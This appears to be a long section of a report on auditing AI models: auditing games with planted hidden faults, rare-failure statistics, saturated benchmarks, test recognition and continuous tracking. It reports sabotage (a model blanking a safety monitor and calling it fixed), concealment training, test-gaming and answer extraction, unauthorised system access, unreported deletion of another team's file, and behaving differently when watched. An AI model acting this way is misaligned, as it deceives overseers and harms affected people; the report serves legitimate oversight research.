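Even the 42% may be too high, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agents as well as to test them. The company took precautions against tuning the agents to this game but acknowledges the figure may be unrepresentative. The agents also had difficulties that people don't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so their score is a poor guide to how human auditors would do with the same tools.

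Anthropic tested two other designs. In 88% of its runs, the test-writing agent produced a test that separated models with the target behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The breadth-first agent brought out seven of ten planted behaviours (exact 95% confidence interval 35% to 93%).

The test-writing agent scores highest partly because its task is the easiest, since it is told in advance what to look for. Anthropic's three figures are therefore a poor way to choose between the designs.

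### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test audit methods on more than one test case. Its main set of 56 models covers 14 hidden behaviours, including inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and then used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing, which produced four models per behaviour.

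The agent investigated each model 16 times, so each figure below comes from 896 investigations. The agent could always talk to the target. The figures show how often one of its ten final guesses was right when it also had the listed tool.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write users' messages in many settings | 53.2% |
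| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques did better than plain conversation only when the agent had a helper model. Without one, the agent apparently didn't try them often enough or with enough variety. All three work from outside the model being audited, so their success is encouraging for auditors without internal access, provided the developer allows such unusual prompting.

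Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had planted the fault as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but with only 22.2% of those that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, the hardest, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than by only talking to the model, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

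The most successful tool found 86.6% of the faults in the first of these groups. It has the target model continue raw text, which is close to how the models in that group learned about their own behaviour. An auditor of an ordinary model couldn't assume that the training data described the fault.

The interpretability tools showed a similar pattern. Across the five configurations that read or changed the target's internal activity, average success on the easiest group rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered success by almost four percentage points. They could still make a large difference for a particular fault. In one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, conversation alone exposed the hostility in one of 16 attempts, compared with eight using the autoencoder and 14 using activation oracles. But two of the helper-model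 techniques exposed it in 15 attempts without access to the model's internal activity.

Which method worked better depended on the fault. With conversation alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the first fault in 37 attempts and the second in 41. An auditor who wanted to catch both would do better to run two investigations, one with the transcripts and one without, than to use only the method with the better average.

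At some of these rates, a clean report may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 86.6% of faults, a clean report reduces the chance that the model is faulty from 10% to about 1.5%. If the auditor finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Readers of a real audit report don't know which rate is closer, because nobody knows how hard the fault would be to find.

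AuditBench can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it is faulty. It is also lenient, because it allows ten guesses. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours and submitted the same ten every time, without talking to a model, would succeed in 71% of cases, well above the best real result. The test therefore works only if agents don't know the list of behaviours. That list is now public, so future agents may have seen it in training.

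### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

One way to test an auditing tool is to run it on a faulty model and check whether the output contains enough information to identify the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test and found that tools that passed often failed to improve an auditing agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents leave good tools unused or use them poorly. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of the technique.

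A tool can also mislead an agent. Agents that read Petri's transcript summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised. Steering the target towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

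Even an agent with the right clue may not know how to use it. One target cheated on programming problems, and the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. The clue looks obvious once someone has suggested cheating, but the agent had to think of that explanation among thousands of others.

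A developer could therefore truthfully report that an auditing tool succeeded in a demonstration, and still sell a tool that makes audits worse. It is less clear whether human auditors have the same difficulties. They would probably interpret the programming clue better, but they too might read a vivid summary and stop exploring. The gap may also narrow with better agents, since the investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model by late 2026.

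### Three saboteurs and two sound models

In the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor had to decide whether each of five models was a saboteur or benign. Some were benign, so he could wrongly flag a benign model as well as miss a saboteur. The auditor, Samuel Bowman, is one of the paper's authors and does the same job in Anthropic's pre-release audits.

Anthropic's auditing agent had already produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios. Bowman had two hours, or less than four seconds per transcript, and so mostly had to choose which ones to read. Bowman looked for high sabotage scores and also used a score for unprompted bizarre behaviour, which led to many of the incriminating examples.

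Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. For the saboteurs, Bowman also recommended trying hard to block broad release.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five, so an auditor who knew only the number of saboteurs would be right one time in ten. An auditor who didn't know the number and tossed a coin for each model would be right one time in 32. Bowman's stated confidence and specific examples make a lucky guess even less likely.

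Five models are far too few to establish error rates, though. At 95% confidence, detecting the faults in all three flawed models is consistent with a hit rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

"Below 50%" also covers a wide range of probabilities. One of the benign models had written a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman would have followed this up in a real audit. A company that held back any model with, say, a one-in-five chance of being a saboteur might have delayed a benign one. The right threshold depends on how much harm a saboteur could do compared with the harm from delay.

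The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three.

In other respects it was easier, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and each sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate. One was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the monitor fixed. If a saboteur's every action could pass for an honest mistake, an auditor would have to show that the saboteur's work was worse on average than it should be. Anthropic had not seen its agents do that kind of investigation well.

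The auditor missed evidence even with the obvious saboteurs. When the researchers had one saboteur continue from the words "The next time I'm deployed", which nobody had tried during the game, it stated a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

### Telling a faulty model from its sound twin

A stricter test uses pairs of models that differ only in the planted fault, so finding an oddity that both models share doesn't count as a success.

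*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports such a test with five pairs. Each faulty model behaved well unless its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, in which case it might, for instance, fail to mention an obvious danger or do only part of a task. The researchers tried ten prompting techniques that auditors use to get past a model's normal behaviour, and collected 100 answers from each model with each technique.

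All ten techniques failed to distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones, producing bad answers from both equally often. If the auditing game had included only faulty models, some of those answers would have looked like successful detections.

The researchers' proposed method did separate all five pairs. They retrained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allowed only about 5% of each model's parameters to change. A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it more readily than the other model. When a larger share of the parameters could change, both models learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

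An auditor of a real model has no fault-free version to compare it with, so the researchers also retrained each faulty model on all five behaviours to see whether it learned its own behaviour best. All did except the model that left tasks unfinished, because none of the five learned that behaviour under the restriction.

This method needs examples of the fault, so an auditor can use it to confirm a suspicion but not to form one. It also doesn't reveal when the model misbehaves. The researchers haven't yet established how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm. A developer could find out by testing many ordinary models for a long list of behaviours the models don't have.

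*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes another game with paired models. Auditors who had hints about the fault used methods based on adversarial attacks to identify the faulty model in every pair of small image-recognition networks. Few of these methods worked on language models, where the auditors again needed hints. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from sound ones.

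### Whether planted faults are a fair test

The main objection to all these results is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this applies to their models. They planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be more spread out. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the 2025 game, because auditors of a real model can't expect to find a few documents that explain everything.

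Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Many natural faults are in plain view, but most models with planted faults were also trained to conceal them. AuditBench's document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before that training and about 2% after the stronger version of it. An auditor that does badly on such models might still notice a natural fault, such as a model flattering everyone.

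Defenders of auditing games argue that when a method misses a planted fault, this at least shows that the method can miss faults. They are right, and this is why failures are more informative than successes. If conversation alone exposes a planted hostility to regulation in one attempt out of 16, a single conversation is not enough to rule out the same hostility in a released model.

But the reply holds only when the method is meant to catch the kind of fault that was planted. Petri's transcripts lowered the agent's success on AuditBench, but Petri's original scenarios were mostly about sabotage, which few of the AuditBench faults involved. In the test with real saboteurs, an internal version of Petri produced the transcripts used to identify all three. Someone who saw only the AuditBench result might have discarded a tool that works for its main purpose.

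A few natural faults provide a more direct check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that the limited-retraining method worked on two of them. Google's open model Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it relearned this under restrictions that held back two models without the tendency. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When only 5% of its adjustable numbers could change, retraining it to do this had 64% of the effect of full retraining, compared with none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had already found both faults by other means, so these tests show only that the method can confirm known faults.

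Anthropic's breadth-first agent uncovered several unplanned behaviours in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language. This shows that the agent can find faults that weren't deliberately planted, but nobody can calculate its hit rate without knowing how many it missed.

An audit can miss a fault because it overlooks the records that contain it, a weakness that most auditing games don't test. In 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and then scanned about 141,000 of them. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

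The agent missed the fourth incident because nobody had given it the relevant transcripts. Auditors can't fail this way in an auditing game, because the organisers give them the faulty model and its data. To test for this failure, a developer could plant marked transcripts in different parts of its archives and count how many reach the auditor.

Anthropic's staff and research fellows ran the 2025 game, AuditBench and the test with saboteurs. To their credit, they have published results that reflect badly on their tools. But other groups might plant faults that Anthropic's researchers wouldn't think of, and an auditor who has practised mainly on one company's tests may have learned what kinds of faults that company tends to plant.

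### Whether two auditors would agree

Another way to judge auditors is to have two of them examine the same system independently. If they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. This requires no planted fault, so it could work on a real model whose faults, if any, are unknown.

The raw agreement rate can mislead when most systems pass. If two auditors each pass 90% of models at random, they will agree on 82% of them, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the auditors agreed on 90% of models, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is moderate agreement.

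AuditBench gives some idea of how consistent a single AI auditor is. The agent with the autoencoder found one model's hostility to regulation in eight of 16 attempts. Of the 120 possible pairs of attempts, 64 pair a success with a failure, so two investigations by the same agent, with the same tools and the same target, would disagree slightly more often than not. Agreement would be much higher for faults that the agent almost always finds or almost always misses, but it would not be reassuring if the agent were missing the fault.

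There is much less evidence about human auditors and whole companies. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously assessed each other's models. Comparing each outside assessment with the developer's own could show what an outsider notices, but calculating a rate of agreement would require both to use the same questions and scale. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a different kind of comparison, because METR read Anthropic's argument before forming its own view. These reviews show that agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about the evidence, since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but did not accept that its evidence was adequate.

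If two auditors list the separate faults they find, the overlap can also be used to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the faults the first one found, so if the two worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the faults. Since the second found ten, there are about 20 in total. Together the auditors found 16, so they missed about four.

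The estimate is too low if the auditors have the same blind spots. If the system had ten more faults that neither auditor could notice, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 20. Two firms that use the same auditing agent might well share blind spots. Planting a few faults of very different kinds before both audits would help reveal this, since independent auditors should miss different ones.

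## Whether audits can keep pace with the systems

In a real audit, a fault may appear once in a million conversations, and the model may have become too capable for the tests or learned to recognise them. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the auditors publish, whereas in an experiment with planted faults the model stays the same until the auditors finish.

### Rare failures

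Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and an auditor examines *n* conversations picked independently and at random from ordinary use. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

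Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three used in earlier sections.

To rule out a failure rate of one per million, an auditor needs about three million conversations without a failure. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100 failures daily at that rate.

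The model also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If it failed on average once in two million conversations, half the limit, it would complete three million without a failure only 22% of the time. An auditor who saw one failure would need about 4.7 million conversations in total to support the same claim.

The calculation fails if the tests are too alike. Three million variations on 1,000 scripted prompts could all miss the same fault. METR (2026) faced this problem on a smaller scale when it considered measuring which tasks a model completes 99% of the time. It estimated it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, which is what the rule of three gives for a 1% failure rate. Almost none of those tasks could be broken. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98% and appear to fall short of 99% reliability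 at every length.

Random sampling is also inefficient when failures cluster. Suppose a model fails only when a user pastes in a contract written in Welsh, which happens in one in 100,000 conversations, and fails in one in ten of those. Its overall failure rate is one per million, so a random sample would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a failure. An auditor who suspected Welsh contracts could test them directly and would need only 29 conversations for the same chance.

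Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

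Those figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the contestants were trying to make them fail. In the Welsh example, a targeted search would show that the model mishandles one contract in ten, but the overall failure rate also depends on how often people paste in such contracts. If they did so in one in 1,000 conversations instead of one in 100,000, these failures would be 100 times as common.

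Comparing models by targeted search is risky. Anthropic warns that one model may seem to fail less often than another only because the search missed the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail. It adds that the importance of an alarming transcript depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

The developer's own records could supply the missing data on how often failures occur. A service with 100 million conversations a day collects three million in about 43 minutes, so the difficulty after release is recognising the failures. If one conversation in a million contained a failure, an AI judge that wrongly flagged only one conversation in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

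### Tests that models outgrow

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, an auditor needs tests that the model fails. A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of its tasks. It can still show what they can do, but it no longer shows the limits of their abilities.

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then has a model attempt the same tasks six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The curve has this form:

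chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* were eight hours and *k* were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, based on how long the task takes people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results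 on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the code.

METR can locate the 50% point reliably only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set but acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

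According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so observers could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. As a result, they couldn't tell whether an apparent acceleration in AI progress was real.

Cheating also made evaluation harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

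| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI provided. Saturation can therefore make an outside evaluator more dependent on the company it is evaluating.

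METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update raises the limit of what METR can measure, but Kinniment and colleagues still say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

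Part of the difficulty is that a program often can't check whether a long task succeeded. Newsroom America reports that METR included some tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and that models did worse than people on them. Tests like these are further from saturation, but the auditor needs people to set the standard for marking the answers.

Two outside analyses suggest caution about individual time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The models found 30-minute tasks barely harder than two-minute ones, but difficulty climbed steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An auditor who extrapolated from the short tasks could badly misjudge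 progress on the long ones.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined METR's practice of treating the human time for each task as exact, although some times come from only a few attempts or from estimates. Correcting for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's timings were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. Such a shift would matter little for forecasting the trend, but a great deal to an auditor deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

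#### A test that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified illustrates another way a test becomes less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to write code that fixes each one. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after people had checked the problems, and developers widely used it to report their models' progress.

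In February 2026, OpenAI recommended abandoning the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen problems and solutions from the benchmark during training.

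The faulty problems make up about 16% of the test. If their checks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. A higher score might then come mainly from memorising the answers the checks accept. Much of the limit on scores came from the test itself, but the slow progress could easily have been mistaken for models reaching the limit of their ability.

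OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Auditors who adopt a popular test may therefore need to check it as carefully as they check the model, starting with the questions that every model gets wrong.

#### What harder tests cost

Someone has to write each long task, check that it can be solved, and find people to attempt it. As an illustration, if an expert costs $100 an hour and three experts each spend 40 hours on a task, timing them costs $12,000. Timing experts on 100 such tasks would cost $1.2 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks and replacing broken ones. The cost of timing grows in proportion to a task's length, and the task length auditors need is doubling every few months.

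Running the tests is slow as well. METR's older set requires about 1,000 attempts per model, which could in theory be finished in a day but takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people review suspected cheating.

METR announced in January that it was working on harder evaluations, and almost ten months passed before its November update. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown about 6.5-fold in that period, so a test designed in January to be twice as hard as necessary would have become too easy before the update.

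METR is also trying out a measure that doesn't need ever longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned them help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

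The same task can distinguish a third model from a fourth as long as the program can still be improved. But this was only one task, and the result compares two models without showing what either could do alone. An auditor could use this kind of comparison to check a claim that a new model speeds up research only slightly, but it would be much less useful for checking whether a model could escape from a company's control.

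### Models that recognise a test

In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became openly suspicious during a test of political flattery that the testers called "somewhat clumsy", and told them it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening (Fortune, 2025). In a more systematic study, researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models were good at telling tests from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

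A model that recognises tests can make an auditor's measurements badly wrong without leaving any sign. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in only 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 4% of real sessions and of tests it doesn't recognise. The auditor will measure a rate of (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 4%), or about 0.3%, which is less than a tenth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the random error but bring the estimate no closer to 4%. If the model wrote down its suspicions, the auditor could discard those tests and get a better estimate from the rest, but newer models write them down less often.

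#### The Transluce study

Transluce's August 2026 study of user identity provides the best evidence of this change. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used 280 real or invented identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. They put each person's email address, name and occupation where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally supplies such details, and kept everything else in the task the same.

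Claude had to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would actually act that way, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful. None of these tasks had anything to do with who was asking.

Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was an average of 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving the hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. An auditor could reasonably ignore most of these small differences.

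A few individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from her as suspicious. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and think it almost certainly arose by accident in training.

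They then compared the Askell identity with a few others on 24 models from six model families. The Askell identity lowered confidence in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The effect didn't consistently grow or shrink in newer models, but the written evidence of it mostly disappeared. The user's identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning records and 64% of those from the older Chinese model GLM-4.6, but in less than 3% of those from the newest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was the clear exception among recent models.

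A low rate of such mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't notice who was there. The effect on Claude's confidence also persisted when the researchers turned off written reasoning, so reading the reasoning more carefully might not have revealed it.

The study is weaker evidence about tests in general. A model can recognise a researcher without concluding that the conversation is a test, and Claude rarely mentioned either in the main experiment. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others, including one in which the model had to judge whether an agent had cheated. The effects may be smaller or absent on tasks with more objective answers. The researchers mostly measured answers to single prompts, so they don't know whether a model would do a long, dangerous task differently for different people.

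Auditors can act on the result fairly easily. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An auditor could run the same test with several real and invented identities and compare the answers. Detailed marking instructions may also help, since three of the four sets that the researchers tried removed the difference in grades.

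#### Watching real use

Chiodo goes further, telling Krywko that testing environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors have to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Transluce's Steinhardt, who worked on the identity study, doubts that having people evaluate random samples of real use is the answer, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

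They are describing different tasks. A sample of real sessions gives a fair estimate of how often a model misbehaves now, because there is no test for the model to recognise. It can't show what the model would do with a tool it doesn't have yet, and it can't be used to clear a model for release, because nobody has used that model yet. It is also a poor way to find rare failures, for the reasons given above.

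Data from real use would be most valuable for checking the tests. An auditor could compare how often a model cheats in tests with how often it cheats in similar real work inside the company. If it cheated in 1% of tests and 6% of real tasks, the tests would be misleading, even if nobody knew why. If the rates matched, auditors would have more reason to use the tests for situations that haven't arisen yet. The comparison requires access to internal records, and it works only for behaviour that auditors can recognise both in tests and in real work.

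METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour and would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. If future models show far less of it, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which has happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Embedded auditors who follow a model through training would be better placed to find out.

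### Conclusions that go out of date

Further training can change all of a model's weights at once. A developer who trains a model to write better code may also make it more willing to cheat, and can't tell by looking at the weights. A later checkpoint may therefore have lost a virtue that the auditor found in an earlier one, or gained a new ability.

Even closely related models can differ a lot. Gray Swan lists two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, under dates six days apart in November 2026. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. An auditor who had tested only Neon and applied its rate to all Gemini 4 models would have underestimated Hydrogen's rate by more than half.

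#### Conditions and expiry dates

An auditor can deal with part of this problem by stating what has to stay the same for a conclusion to hold. METR did so after evaluating GPT-5 in August 2025, when it found that small further developments of similar models were also unlikely to be dangerous by automating research or running copies of themselves beyond anyone's control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November, METR could ask the narrower question of what had changed. It judged that nothing important for these risks had changed in the model's architecture, access to tools and resources, or training incentives. The model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was also in line with the trend.

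This saves work, but an outsider can't observe a model's training incentives by talking to it. Someone inside the company has to report changes to those incentives, or an auditor has to be there to see them.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's agents couldn't secretly copy themselves to outside computers. That conclusion could lapse if the company gave the agents new network permissions, if its monitors stopped covering part of the agents' work, or if a new model scored above an agreed level on a hacking test. The conclusion should also have an expiry date, in case something changes that nobody thought to list.

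Auditors can use the pace of progress to choose that date roughly. Suppose an auditor considers a model safe for some role because its time horizon is a quarter of what a dangerous task would require. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, new models will reach the required horizon in about seven months. If the first model's true horizon was 2.3 times the measured figure, they will reach it in less than three. An annual audit would be too infrequent in either case.

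Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of slower-moving things, such as governance and safety culture, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Automated tests would run continuously on what changes fastest, such as the model's responses and the software settings around it.

METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to examine companies on a regular schedule, whether or not they were releasing anything. METR expected the report's conclusion to become outdated quickly because it thought rogue deployments would probably become substantially harder to stop within months. METR's next exercise apparently covered only Anthropic, so in early December its latest conclusion about Google, Meta and OpenAI was still the one from spring, which was almost nine months old.

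#### Continuous testing from outside

The simplest continuous test is to send a model the same requests every day and check whether its responses change. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests each night and the model normally refuses 980. Chance alone would usually move that count by no more than about nine, so a fall to 950 would be a clear sign that something had changed. The auditor could then ask the developer whether it had altered the model or a filter, which the test wouldn't reveal.

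Gray Swan's tracker, which opened to the public on 1 December 2026, is a broader version of this. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan runs its tests on each new release and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which was one of the problems that ruined SWE-bench Verified.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

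Cheating rates across 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences among the best models are less meaningful, because each score is an average over only 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario, and in no others, would score 0.8%. Estimates for individual scenarios are also imprecise. Five runs without cheating are consistent with a true cheating rate of up to 45%, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05.

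An automated count of cheating will probably be too low as well. The UK's AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and checked that model against examples people had found by hand. The model may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its published rates as lower bounds. An agent that got better at hiding its cheating could therefore appear to cheat less.

A customer choosing between agents can learn something from the tracker within weeks of a release, much sooner than from any deep audit. But Gray Swan uses its scenarios to search specifically for cheating, so an agent that cheats in 8% of them may cheat at a different rate in a customer's work. Models that companies keep for internal use also don't have to appear in a public tracker.

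### What more auditors could change

More staff would help auditors most in keeping up with how quickly systems change. METR says limited capacity is one reason it skips some releases. When it last updated its list, the recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Extra staff could run more evaluations at once and review a system whenever a condition lapsed. They could also search for rare failures in more places, but estimating how often those failures happen requires usage records and better ways to recognise them.

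Hiring more auditors would do little on its own about evaluation awareness, because if the model recognises their tests, a hundred auditors would get the same wrong answer as one. Steinhardt told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

Harder tests need people, but hiring more of them doesn't make a long task much quicker to time. METR counts a task as long only if each step depends on what came before, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems that many people could share don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Timing a person on a six-month task takes six months, and at the present rate models' time horizons would roughly triple in that time. Auditors who want to set an upper limit on future models will increasingly have to do so without first watching a person finish the work.

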